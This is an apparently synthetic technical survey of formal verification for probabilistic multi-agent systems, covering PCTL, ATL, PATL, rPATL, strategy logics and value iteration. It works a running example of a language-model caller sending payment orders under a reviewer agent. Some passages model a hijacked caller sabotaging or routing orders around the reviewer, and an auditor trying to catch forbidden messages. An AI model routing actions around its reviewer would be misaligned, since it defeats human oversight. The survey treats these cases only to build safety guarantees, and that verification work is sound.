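# Formal verification of probabilistic multi-agent systems: safety constraints and resource bounds

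## How a system of agents acting under chance is modelled

Formal verification of probabilistic multi-agent systems uses mathematical proof to establish what groups of agents can achieve when their actions have uncertain results. An agent is anything that makes choices, whether a robot, a program or a person. A typical question is whether a group of agents can finish a task within a given budget with probability at least 0.95, whatever the others do. Nguyen and Rakib (2023), in *Formal Modelling and Verification of Probabilistic Resource Bounded Agents*, ask this about firefighting robots that have to save a building on a limited supply of electricity and water. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, give the example that a vehicle's control software should always be able to stop it safely with probability at least 0.99, regardless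 of what other road users do.

The standard method is model checking, an automatic procedure that decides whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formula. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs someone tried, it accounts for every run the model allows. The user first writes the model, which sets out the possible situations, the choices open to each agent, and the probabilities of what follows. The user then writes the requirement as a formula in a logic with exact rules of meaning, and a program works out whether the formula holds or computes the relevant probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the open-source model checker Storm, adds a last step in which the user extracts diagnostic information, such as the best plan.

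The proof, however, is about the model. If the model gives an action a 5% chance of causing harm and the true rate is 9%, the mathematics is still correct, but the real system is more dangerous than calculated. *Quest for correctness*, a set of RWTH Aachen lecture slides on model checking, warns that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system". The slides also note that writing the model exposes inconsistencies and ambiguities in the design before any computation is done.

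A model can be misleading because it omits relevant facts, even if its probabilities are correct. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Their model tracks the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the throw of the die. It leaves out the number of players and the contents of the basket because neither affects who wins. The full game then has about 22,500 states. Mapping many real situations to fewer states, each described by a few chosen facts, is called abstraction. The rules of a board game are enough to determine whether the omissions are harmless, but a hospital robot or a payment system has no complete rulebook, so whether the chosen facts are enough is an empirical question that model checking cannot settle.

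### Chance, choice and several choosers

The simplest model is the Markov chain, which moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. It consists of a set of states, called the state space, a probability P(s,t) of moving from s to t for every pair of states, and a labelling that gives the basic facts true in each state. The probabilities P(s,t) from any state s add up to 1. For example, a radio link that delivers each message with probability 0.9 and otherwise tries again is a Markov chain with two states, "waiting" and "delivered". A modeller who cares about the past can include it in the state, for instance by counting failed attempts, but this makes the state space larger.

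A run is an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. Systems that stop also fit this definition, because each final state leads back to itself with probability 1. The probability of a finite beginning of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these products determine the probability of any set of runs that the logics below can describe.

In a Markov decision process, a decision-maker chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A Markov chain is the special case with only one action in every state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid. In one cell, the robot can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it moves to the cell in that direction with probability 0.6 and stays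 where it is with probability 0.4.

We can compute the probability that the robot reaches its goal only after fixing a strategy, which is a rule that tells an agent what to do after each history, the finite part of the run so far. A pure strategy picks a single action, while a mixed one draws the action at random. A memoryless strategy uses only the present state, while a finite-memory strategy also uses a finite memory that it updates during the run. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance remains, and the decision process becomes a Markov chain. Verification, in the strict sense of the 2021 survey, means checking whether a requirement holds under every strategy, and synthesis means searching for one strategy that makes it hold.

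With several agents, the model becomes a concurrent stochastic game. In each state, all agents choose actions simultaneously, and the combination of actions determines a probability distribution over the next state. An agent with nothing to decide in a state idles there. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of two users of a shared wireless channel, each with enough energy for one transmission. Each user chooses to send or wait, and if both send at once, the transmissions succeed only with probability q because of interference. The game is turn-based if exactly one agent has a real choice in each state, and it is a Markov decision process if that agent is the same throughout.

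A model of simultaneous choice must specify what each agent knows when it chooses. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), describe a process that may turn on a switch x, and an environment that sets a second switch y at every step. Suppose the environment wants the two switches always to agree. If it must set y without seeing what the process does in the same step, no strategy guarantees this. If it can see the process's choice first, it can copy x and succeed every time. Both games have the same set of possible runs, so that set does not determine what each agent can bring about.

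A coalition is the set of agents whose joint ability is being analysed. All other agents are treated as opponents, even if they are indifferent or friendly. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so that a guarantee holds however the other agents behave and whatever their motives. The highest probability that a coalition can guarantee in this sense is called its value. Achieving it sometimes requires a mixed strategy, in which agents choose their actions at random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

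### A caller and a reviewer

A small invented example has all of these elements. Two agents, a caller and a reviewer, share one task. The caller might be a language-model agent that sends payment orders to a bank's programming interface, and the reviewer might be an agent that checks each order before it goes out. The task starts in the state *open*. The other two states, *done* and *harm*, are final. After a retry, the task is still open and both agents choose again. Costs are in credits.

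| Caller | Reviewer | Caller pays | Reviewer pays | Done | Retry (still open) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calls | idles (plain call) | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| calls | reviews (reviewed call) | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| idles | idles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| idles | reviews | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose first that credits are unlimited, the caller calls whenever the task is open, and the reviewer always idles. These two strategies turn the game into a Markov chain. Let p be the probability of ever reaching *done* from *open*. The first call succeeds with probability 0.70 and leads back to *open* with probability 0.25, where the chance of success is again p. So p = 0.70 + 0.25p, which gives p = 0.70/0.75 = 0.933. Summing the geometric series of probabilities for success at the first call (0.70), the second (0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175), and so on gives the same answer. Retrying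 forever has probability 0, so the remaining 0.067 is the probability of harm.

If the reviewer checks every call instead, the equation becomes p = 0.80 + 0.19p, so p = 0.80/0.81 = 0.988. The probability of harm falls to 0.012, less than a fifth of what it was. The system therefore meets a requirement of 0.95 with reviewed calls but not with plain ones.

Both figures depend on the assumption that every attempt has the same odds, however many have already failed. A real caller that has misread its instructions once may well misread them again, in which case 0.933 is too optimistic. To correct for this, the modeller can split *open* into several states according to the number of failures and then find the odds in each, which is usually the harder part.

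The example also shows why it matters whether a property must hold under every strategy or only under some strategy. If the two agents are treated as a single decision-maker, the probability of harm is at most 0.067 under every strategy, because the most dangerous thing the pair can do is make plain calls until they reach a final outcome. There is no similar guarantee of success, because a pair that idles forever finishes with probability 0.

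### Next, until, eventually and always

Requirements usually concern whole runs, and logicians describe these with temporal operators. For any facts a and b:

- *next* a (written X a) holds on a run if a is true in the second state, one step from the start;
- a *until* b (a U b) holds if b becomes true at some point and a is true at every step before that;
- *eventually* a (F a) holds if a is true at some point, now or later;
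- *always* a (G a) holds if a is true at every point.

The last two are shorthand and add no expressive power. "Eventually a" is the same as "true until a", and "always a" means that "not a" never happens. Step-bounded versions also exist. For example, F with the bound ≤10 requires a to become true within ten steps.

With plain calls, the probability of "next *done*" from *open* is 0.70, and that of "eventually *done*" is 0.933. "Always not *harm*" is a safety constraint, a requirement that a harmful state is never reached, or is reached with at most a stated probability. In this model, its probability is 0.933 with plain calls and 1 if both agents idle. A person who specifies only the safety constraint may therefore get a system that is provably correct but useless. "Not *harm* until *done*" avoids this problem because it holds only on runs that reach *done*.

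### The two parent logics

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes the probability that runs of a Markov chain have a given property. Its predecessor, computation tree logic, could express only that all runs from a state have some property, or that at least one does. PCTL replaces "all" and "at least one" with a probability threshold. The formula P≥0.95 [F *done*] is true at a state if the runs from there that eventually reach *done* have a total probability of at least 0.95. It is true at *open* when every call gets a review and false when none does. Since each such formula is either true or false at a state, it can be nested inside others. An engineer can require, for example, that whenever a request arrives, service follows within two steps with probability at least 0.98. Checking a finite chain against a PCTL formula takes a number of arithmetic operations that grows only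 polynomially with the size of the chain and the formula.

*The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025) settled a related question that had been open for 30 years by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every PCTL formula, whether some Markov chain satisfies it. The problem is far harder than classic undecidable problems such as whether a program halts. Part of the difficulty is that some PCTL formulas hold only in chains with infinitely many states. An algorithm does exist for formulas that distinguish only between probability 0, probability 1 and anything in between. The result doesn't affect model checking, where the chain is given, but it means that no tool can reliably check arbitrary PCTL requirements for contradictions before anyone has built a model.

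Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses what coalitions of agents can force. Alur and colleagues write ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in front of a temporal operator, where A is a coalition, and explain its meaning as a game between a protagonist, who chooses for the agents in A, and an antagonist, who chooses for everyone else. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *done* is true if the protagonist has a strategy that leads to *done* whatever the antagonist does. In one of their examples, a train asks to enter a railway gate, and a controller can grant, refuse or delay the request. The controller alone can force "always outside the gate" by never granting the request. The train cannot force "eventually in the gate" alone, but the two together can. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "some run" if A contains all the agents and "all runs" if A is empty, and computation tree logic can already express both. ATL adds the coalitions in between. For example,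 computation tree logic can express that all the processors in a computer could cooperate to let one of them read a memory cell, while ATL can also express that this processor can read the cell whatever the other processors do.

ATL has no probabilities, though, and in its original models the agents' choices fully determine the next state. Modelling the caller and the reviewer this way requires treating chance as a third player who may pick any outcome that the table makes possible. If chance is an opponent, the two agents cannot force *done*, with or without reviews, because chance can pick harm on the first call. If chance joins their coalition, they can always succeed. Neither version distinguishes a 5% risk of harm from a 1% risk. PCTL can express the difference, but it describes a chain in which all choices are already fixed, so it cannot express what the caller could do against an uncooperative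 reviewer. The question about finishing with probability at least 0.95 whatever the others do needs a coalition and a threshold in the same formula.

### Two meanings of "resource-bounded"

The literature uses the term "resource-bounded" for two unrelated limits. In the work of Nguyen and Rakib, a resource-bounded agent is one whose actions each consume a whole number of units of each resource. One firefighter in their example uses a unit of electricity to sense a fire, and a unit each of electricity and water to pump. Idling is always available and consumes nothing, so an agent with no resources left can still make a move and the game never gets stuck. Their budgets are hard limits that no possible run may exceed. Several older probabilistic logics deal instead with expected cost, the average over all runs, which a single run may far exceed.

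The other meaning concerns the agent's own memory or computing power. A strategy, as defined above, may react differently to each of infinitely many possible histories. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, object that neither people nor small devices can follow such a plan. They study strategies written as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, where the agent applies the first rule whose condition fits. A voter in their example needs seven rules, which include scanning the ballot if the voter has one and has not scanned it, entering the vote after scanning, cancelling it if the signature check fails, and, as the last rule, doing nothing if no other rule applies. The size of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, so limiting the size limits how complicated the agent's plan can be.

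*Game-Theoretic Semantics for ATL+ with Applications to Model Checking* (2017) notes that in plain ATL, memoryless strategies can achieve everything that strategies with perfect recall can. Other work limits memory to make the problem solvable. When agents see only part of a system that also involves chance, no algorithm can answer every question about what they can force, so Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023) consider only agents without memory in *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*.

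A strategy can meet one of the two limits without meeting the other. "Call whenever the task is open" is about as simple as a strategy gets, but no fixed number of credits is certain to cover it, since any number of retries in a row is possible. A caller with three credits has to know when it has made its third call, so it needs either a memory or a state that records the balance.

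## Stating what agents can guarantee, and with what probability

Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL) puts the coalition of ATL and the threshold of PCTL into one formula. Chen and Lu (2007), in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm*, defined it for concurrent stochastic games. A typical formula about the caller and the reviewer is

⟨⟨caller⟩⟩ P≥0.93 [F *done*]

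which reads, from left to right:

- ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩: the caller has a strategy such that, whatever strategy the reviewer follows,
- P≥0.93: with probability at least 0.93,
- [F *done*]: the run eventually reaches *done*.

The formula is true at *open* because the caller can call whenever the task is open, and this plan succeeds with probability 0.933 even in the worst case, where the reviewer never reviews. With a threshold of 0.95, the formula is false for the caller alone but true for the coalition of both agents, who can agree to review every call.

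The grammar has state formulas, which are true or false at a state, and path formulas, which are true or false on a run. A state formula is a basic fact, a combination of state formulas using "not" and "and", or a coalition formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P⋈r[ψ], where ⋈ is <, ≤, ≥ or >, r is a number between 0 and 1, and ψ is a path formula. A path formula applies one temporal operator, "next", "until" or "release", to state formulas. The release formula a R b requires b to hold up to and including the step at which a first becomes true, or forever if a never does.

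The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P⋈r[ψ] holds at a state if there is a strategy for A such that, for every strategy of the agents outside A, the runs satisfying ψ have a total probability p with p ⋈ r. This order of quantifiers means that the coalition commits to its strategy first, and the outside agents can tailor theirs to it. The only thing they cannot foresee is the outcome of the coalition's random draws.

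Formulas with ≤ are easy to misread. Belardinelli and colleagues give the example ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≤1/4[X *selected*] for a hiring committee. By their definition, it is true if coalition C has a strategy that keeps the probability of the current candidate being selected at or below one quarter, which a very powerful coalition may well have. However, they gloss the formula as a limit of one quarter on the probability with which C ensures that the candidate is selected. Expressing that limit requires a negation: ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩P>1/4[X *selected*].

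### Writing down safety constraints

The most common constraint is a limit on the probability of harm, and its strength depends on which agents the brackets name. If they name none, the limit must hold whatever the two agents do. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩P≤0.07[F *harm*] is true at *open*, where the probability of harm never exceeds 0.067. If the brackets name the reviewer, the limit can be tighter. ⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩P≤0.02[F *harm*] is true because a reviewer that checks every step keeps the probability of harm to 0.012, even if the caller calls as often as it can.

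That second formula also shows the standard way to write a guarantee against a compromised agent, which is to leave the agent out of the coalition. The guarantee then covers everything the model allows the agent to do, including deliberate sabotage, but nothing that the model omits. If a hijacked caller could send payment orders around the reviewer, for example, the 0.012 would not apply. When nobody knows which agent is compromised, writing a separate formula for each suspect is not enough, because the honest agents can then use a different defence in each case, as if they knew whom to defend against. Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013) make this point in *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems* about a network of sensors, some of them faulty. Their analysis assumes that the working sensors know which ones are faulty, so its results are upper bounds on what a real network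 could achieve.

When an approval must come before an action, the right operator is "release". The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥1[*approved* R ¬*paid*] requires that no payment happens before or in the same step as the first approval. "Not *paid* until *approved*" would be too strong, because it also requires an approval to happen eventually. The release formula protects only the first payment, since it places no restriction on payments after the first approval. If each payment needs its own approval, the state has to record whether there is an unused one, and the requirement becomes "always, *paid* only if an approval was pending". The three states in the caller and reviewer example don't record approvals, so the modeller has to add them before either formula can be checked there.

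Bounded response, the requirement that a request gets an answer within a few steps, can be written by nesting:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ P≥1 [G (*open* → ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F≤3 *done*])]

Whatever happens, whenever the task is open, the caller can finish within three steps with probability at least 0.9, because three plain calls succeed with probability 0.70 + 0.175 + 0.044 = 0.919. This property holds even on a run where the caller idles forever, since the caller could still finish from any point in the run. To require that the caller does finish, the engineer must put the whole pattern under one strategy, as in ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥0.9[G(*request* → F≤3 *served*)]. The threshold then applies to all the requests in a run together. A server that receives requests without end and misses each deadline independently with probability 0.02 will eventually miss one with probability 1, so it fails this formula at every threshold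 above zero.

Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, wrote constraints of this kind for Perun, an 11.5-metre suborbital rocket from the Polish company SpaceForest. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting transitions in flight records and simulator runs, and classed a state as good if the rocket was close to its planned position, velocity and attitude. One of their formulas requires that the rocket can ensure, with probability at least p, that it is in a good state whenever its engine is disengaged. In a model without probabilities, the requirement held at every time resolution. In the probabilistic model with full observation, it failed at every resolution for p = 0.9. For p = 0.5, it held with time steps of 1 second, failed with 0.5, held with 0.2 and failed with 0.1.

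The alternating verdicts suggest that the answer at 0.5 depends as much on how the modellers divided time into steps as on the rocket. The favourable result without probabilities also deserves little weight, because the rocket could presumably choose the weather in that model. A strategy that succeeds on every possible run also succeeds with probability 1, so if the two models allow the same transitions, the weather cannot have been an opponent in the model without probabilities.

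### Expected costs

PATL cannot express amounts of money, time or energy. Chen, Forejt and colleagues added these in rPATL, where the r stands for rewards. A reward is any non-negative amount attached to a state or an action, including an amount to be minimised, such as energy use. The new operator, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩R≤x[F φ], is true if coalition C has a strategy that keeps the expected amount accumulated before φ first holds at or below x, whatever the other agents do. One of their example properties is that a sensor can keep its expected energy use below 75 millijoules whatever three others do.

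rPATL has three versions of the operator, which differ in how they treat runs that never reach φ. F∞ assigns such a run infinite cost, F0 assigns it zero, and Fc assigns it the cost it actually accumulated. For example, suppose the caller always calls, the reviewer never reviews, and only the caller's credits count. The expected cost of reaching *done* is then 1/0.75 = 1.33 credits under Fc. It is 0.70/0.75² = 1.24 under F0, which leaves out the cost of failed runs. Under F∞ it is infinite, because 6.7% of runs end in harm and never reach *done*.

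Fc lets the caller satisfy any cost limit by idling, since a task that nobody attempts costs nothing. Under F∞ idling is infinitely expensive, so a sensible requirement here is F∞ with the target "*done* or *harm*". The caller can then guarantee that the task closes at an expected cost of at most 1.33 credits. This is only an average, and with plain calls about 1.6% of runs need more than three credits. Where the cost of individual runs matters, rPATL also has an "until" operator with a cost limit on the run itself. The caller can reach *done* for at most two credits with probability 0.875.

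Another addition helps the designer decide which agents to secure. The designer gives every agent a price, and the formula ⟨⟨?⟩⟩≤y P≥q[ψ] is true if some coalition with a total price of at most y can guarantee ψ with probability at least q.

### Two true formulas and no strategy for both

Both of these formulas are true at *open*:

- ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩ P≥0.93 [F *done*]
- ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩ P≤0.01 [F *harm*]

Both formulas are true, but the caller has no single strategy that nearly always finishes the task and also keeps harm below 1%. Each pair of brackets has its own "there is a strategy", and the strategies are different. The caller can satisfy the first formula by calling every time and the second by idling.

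To see that no strategy does both, suppose the reviewer never reviews, and let n be the expected number of calls under some strategy of the caller. Each call succeeds with probability 0.70 and causes harm with probability 0.05, so the probability of success is 0.70n and the probability of harm is 0.05n. Success is therefore 14 times as likely as harm, however the caller randomises and however much memory it uses. If the probability of harm must be at most 0.01, the caller can guarantee success with probability at most 0.14.

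The caller can reach this cap by making one call with probability 0.2 and then idling for good. A reviewer that does review only improves both figures. Without randomising, the caller cannot guarantee any success within the limit, because a single certain call already carries a 5% risk. If the reviewer joins the coalition, the best ratio rises to 80 successes per harm. The largest success probabilities compatible with various harm limits are:

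| Limit on harm | Caller alone | Caller and reviewer together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.988 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.988 |
| 0.07 | 0.933 | 0.988 |

Joining the two formulas with "and" does not help, because a different strategy can still satisfy each one. The extended logic rPATL* allows both goals in one path formula, ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩P≥q[(F *done*) ∧ (G ¬*harm*)], but this does not help either. It uses one strategy but has only one threshold, and because a run that reaches *done* never reaches *harm* in this model, it is equivalent to the first formula.

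A multi-objective query repairs the problem by placing both thresholds under a single pair of brackets:

⟨⟨caller⟩⟩ (P≥0.14 [F *done*] ∧ P≤0.01 [F *harm*])

This is true, but any value above 0.14 would make it false. In a doctoral thesis, Simaitis extended rPATL with multi-objective queries and implemented them in PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games.

Games with several objectives are harder to analyze. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (2016) proves that algorithms exist for games with two expected totals as objectives, provided that later amounts are discounted or the game is certain to stop. The caller's game is not certain to stop, because the caller can idle forever. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, 2026) studies goals that must hold with probability 1 or with positive probability. When a coalition must meet several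 such reachability and safety goals at once, either the coalition has a strategy that meets them all or the opponent has a strategy that prevents it. When goals are combined arbitrarily with "and", "or" and "not", there are games in which neither side has a winning strategy.

The other repair is to give strategies names. Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, use variables that stand for strategies, much as x stands for a number in algebra. With x for the caller's strategy and y for the reviewer's, the query becomes

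∃x ∀y (P<sub>x,y</sub>(F *done*) ≥ 0.14 ∧ P<sub>x,y</sub>(F *harm*) ≤ 0.01)

The same x appears in both probabilities, so one strategy has to satisfy both limits. The logic can also compare probabilities with each other, add them and multiply them, whereas PATL can only compare each one with a fixed number.

No algorithm can check every formula of Probabilistic Strategy Logic if strategies may remember the past, so the published algorithm considers only memoryless ones. A memoryless caller that calls with any positive probability at *open* will eventually keep calling until the task ends, and it causes harm with probability 0.067 if the reviewer idles. A caller that never calls never succeeds. The formula above is therefore false for memoryless strategies, although it is true in general. The modeller can restore the right answer by splitting *open* into "first step" and "later". *A Hyperlogic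 for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025) offers a related logic, HyperSt², that can still be checked when strategies have a fixed amount of memory, and the caller needs only one bit to remember that the first step has passed.

Named strategies can also be used to state secrecy requirements, which concern what an observer could infer from a run. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2024) adds a term for the probability that an observer can be certain a run has some property, given that it does. An engineer can use this term to limit how often an eavesdropper would know that a message was copied.

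### When outsiders are not enemies

Treating every agent outside the coalition as an opponent is right for an agent that may have been hijacked. For an agent that has its own job to do, this assumption can rule out guarantees that a designer could reasonably rely on. If a designer needs the caller to succeed with probability 0.95, the analysis finds no such guarantee because the reviewer might never review, which nobody expects to happen. A reviewer that also wants the task done will check every call, which is enough to meet the requirement. Adding the reviewer to the coalition assumes too much, namely that it will follow any joint plan the analysis produces.

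Bulling and Jamroga (2009) proposed a middle course, which Belardinelli and colleagues describe as reasoning under assumptions about the opponents' strategies. Their formulas express what a coalition can achieve with a given level of success when the others behave in a specified way. Suppose records show that the reviewer checks each call independently with probability 0.9. A call succeeds with probability 0.79 and causes harm with probability 0.014, so a caller that keeps calling finishes with probability 0.79/0.804 = 0.983. That is well above 0.95, but the guarantee holds only while the reviewer keeps checking calls in this way.

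Chen and colleagues used a fixed assumption about others in a study of a shared local electricity grid. Each household was supposed to start an appliance freely when power was cheap, and only with an agreed probability when the cost exceeded a limit. Earlier simulations had shown that this reduced peak demand if every household complied. Chen and colleagues let some households ignore the limit while the rest followed the rule. They found that a single household or a small group did better by cheating than any larger group did by working together. When they changed the rule so that the grid manager could cancel one job per step above the limit, full cooperation became the best option. Modelling the other households as purely hostile would instead have measured how badly they could treat a household.

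The assumption can also be about the other agents' goals, from which their behaviour follows. A strategy is a best response if the agent using it could not do better by switching while the others keep theirs, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another. Aminof and colleagues express "best response" as a formula requiring that no alternative strategy gives the agent a higher expected payoff than its present one. They can then state that a system has a strategy which achieves its goal with probability 1 whenever the other agents' strategies are best responses. For the caller, the corresponding formula with a threshold of 0.95 is true if the reviewer's payoff is the probability of *done*. If the reviewer's payoff depends only on saving its own credits, its best response is never to review, and the guarantee falls back to 0.933.

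Such formulas, which specify what must hold "whenever the others are in equilibrium", are trivially satisfied if the others have no equilibrium. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, note that for games without a time limit it is still unknown whether an equilibrium always exists, even if each agent just wants to reach some state. With a fixed time limit, one always does. They also show that checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium can take exponential time. Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion in which the strategies must remain best responses after every possible history, is apparently easier because the computation can be split into parallel parts.

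For a limit on harm, it is safer to assume that other agents are hostile, because an agent that has been taken over no longer pursues the payoff its designer specified. Assumptions about agents' habits or goals are easier to defend for performance, where a wrong guess wastes time or money.

### Finding contradictions, and the price of each logic

Because PATL contains PCTL, the result of Chodil and Kučera carries over to it: no algorithm can find every contradiction among PATL requirements before there is a model. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, solve this satisfiability problem for a different logic, the probabilistic alternating-time μ-calculus, which has thresholds for single steps rather than whole runs. Longer requirements come from repetition. The formula

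νZ.(¬*harm* ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩≥0.95 Z)

picks out the largest set Z of harmless states from which, whatever anyone does, the next state is again in Z with probability at least 0.95. Both *open* and *done* belong to it, because no single step carries a risk above 5%.

Risk accumulates over a run even when the risk at each step is limited. A system that takes a fresh 5% risk at every step has only a 49% chance of surviving 14 steps. For goals, a per-step requirement can fail even when the overall probability of success is high enough. The formula μZ.(*done* ∨ ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩≥0.8 Z) holds in the states from which the caller can make progress towards *done* with probability at least 0.8 at each step. It is false at *open*, where a plain call succeeds with probability 0.70, although the caller reaches *done* with probability 0.933 overall. Neither this logic nor PATL can express everything the other can.

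With this restriction, every satisfiable formula has a model of at most exponential size, and an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether a formula is satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues built a solver that does this.

The cost of checking a formula against a given model also varies widely:

| Logic | What it can express | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | what a coalition can force | linear in the size of the model and of the formula |
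| PATL | the same, with probability thresholds | NP ∩ coNP |
| rPATL | expected costs as well | NP ∩ coNP without F0; NEXP ∩ coNEXP with it |
| rPATL* | any combination of temporal operators | doubly exponential time |
| Probabilistic Strategy Logic | named strategies and equilibria | undecidable; for memoryless strategies, exponential space in the model and triply exponential in the formula |
| Probabilistic alternating-time μ-calculus | repeated one-step thresholds | UP ∩ coUP |

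A problem is in NP ∩ coNP if both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. UP ∩ coUP is the subclass in which these proofs are also unique. NEXP ∩ coNEXP is the analogue of NP ∩ coNP with exponentially long proofs. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the stochastic games behind PATL and rPATL, though the methods in use often work well.

F0 takes a lot of computation because the best strategy may have to keep count. Chen and colleagues give the example of a player who earns one unit per round but loses everything with probability 0.1 each time it chooses to stay. A memoryless player can expect at most 2.78 units, while one that stays eight times and then leaves can expect about 3.87.

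When agents choose simultaneously, a coalition may be able to get as close as it likes to a probability r without attaining it. Chen and Lu's algorithm therefore treats "at least r" as "more than r". Taken literally, this gives the wrong answer whenever the coalition can attain r but not exceed it. For example, the caller can avoid harm with probability 1 by idling, but the algorithm would reject ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩P≥1[G ¬*harm*] because no probability is greater than 1. The problem does not arise for reachability and safety goals in the turn-based games of rPATL, where an optimal strategy always exists.

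## Computing the probability a coalition can guarantee

A model checker decides whether ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩ P≥0.93 [F *done*] is true by computing the caller's value for *done* and comparing it with 0.93. Kwiatkowska and colleagues implemented this for games with simultaneous choices in version 3.0 of PRISM-games. The program merges the agents into two players, one that chooses for the whole coalition and one that chooses for everybody else. It then treats each state as a small game in which both players choose once, and solves these games repeatedly until their values converge.

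### A single simultaneous choice

Suppose an auditor can inspect one of two channels while an opponent sends a forbidden message through one of them. Inspecting the wrong channel sometimes works too, because messages leave traces. The probabilities of catching the message are:

| | Opponent uses channel 1 | Opponent uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor inspects channel 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Auditor inspects channel 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

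An auditor that always inspects channel 1 guarantees only 0.2, since the opponent can use channel 2. Always inspecting channel 2 guarantees 0.4, the best a pure strategy can do. If the auditor instead inspects channel 1 with probability x, it catches a message in channel 1 with probability 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.5x, and a message in channel 2 with probability 0.2x + 0.7(1 − x) = 0.7 − 0.5x. The smaller of these probabilities is largest when they are equal, at x = 0.3, where both are 0.55. The auditor cannot do better, because an opponent that picks its channel with a fair coin limits it to 0.55 whichever channel it inspects. By the minimax theorem, the two sides' best guarantees are equal whatever the numbers in the matrix.

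For larger matrices the program solves a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here it maximises v subject to

0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂ ≥ v
0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ ≥ v
x₁ + x₂ = 1, with x₁ and x₂ not negative.

Each opponent action has one constraint of the first kind. The solution gives the value v and the probabilities with which the coalition should choose its actions.

Randomness helps because the opponent may know the auditor's strategy but cannot know the outcome of the draw. The auditor could guarantee only 0.4 if it had to commit openly to a channel first, and 0.7 if it could see the opponent's choice before inspecting. A turn-based model therefore gives the wrong probability for agents that act at the same time. It is too low if the auditor moves first and too high if the opponent does.

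Kwiatkowska and colleagues found the same effect in a model of a futures market, where an investor faces a rival and a market that can bar investors in some months. If both investors cash in during the same month, their profits fall. When the players move in turn, the investor can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 over three months by investing at once. This rises to about 4.33 when they choose simultaneously, if the investor invests in the first month with probability 0.49 and otherwise almost always in the second, so that the rival cannot be sure of choosing the same month.

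### One shared draw or several

Since a single player represents the coalition, the program draws a joint action for all its members. Suppose two auditors catch a message only if both inspect the channel it uses. If they toss one coin and both follow the result, they catch the message with probability 0.5. If each tosses a separate coin, the probability is 0.25, and no other independent probabilities guarantee more.

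PRISM-games reports 0.5 in such a case. This value is correct only if the agents share a source of randomness that the opponent cannot observe, such as a secret seed that both received in advance. Without one, they may achieve much less. Whether opponents share randomness doesn't matter, because against any fixed coalition strategy, some deterministic reply is as damaging as any random one.

### Value iteration

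For longer games, the program works backwards from the target. It starts with V₀(s) = 1 if s is a target state and V₀(s) = 0 otherwise. Target states keep the value 1, and every other state gets a new value in each round:

V<sub>n+1</sub>(s) = val [ Σ<sub>t</sub> P(s,a,b)(t) · V<sub>n</sub>(t) ]<sub>a,b</sub>

The matrix in square brackets has a row for each action a of the coalition and a column for each action b of the others. Its entries are the expected values of the next state, where P(s,a,b)(t) is the probability of moving from s to t, and "val" is the value of the matrix as computed for the auditor. This procedure is value iteration. For the caller's attempt to reach *done*, the matrix at *open* is

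| | Reviewer idles | Reviewer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Caller calls | 0.70 + 0.25V | 0.80 + 0.19V |
| Caller idles | V | V |

where V is the value of *open* from the previous round. With V = 0 the value of the matrix is 0.70, and the following rounds give 0.875, 0.919 and 0.930, on the way to 0.933. In each round calling is better than idling whatever the reviewer does, so the caller has no use for randomness.

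V<sub>n</sub> is exactly the probability that the coalition can guarantee within n steps. A formula with a step bound, such as F≤3 *done*, therefore takes three rounds of computation, and the answer is exact apart from rounding. The best strategy for such a formula may depend on how many steps remain. Without a step bound, the program produces one distribution over actions for each state.

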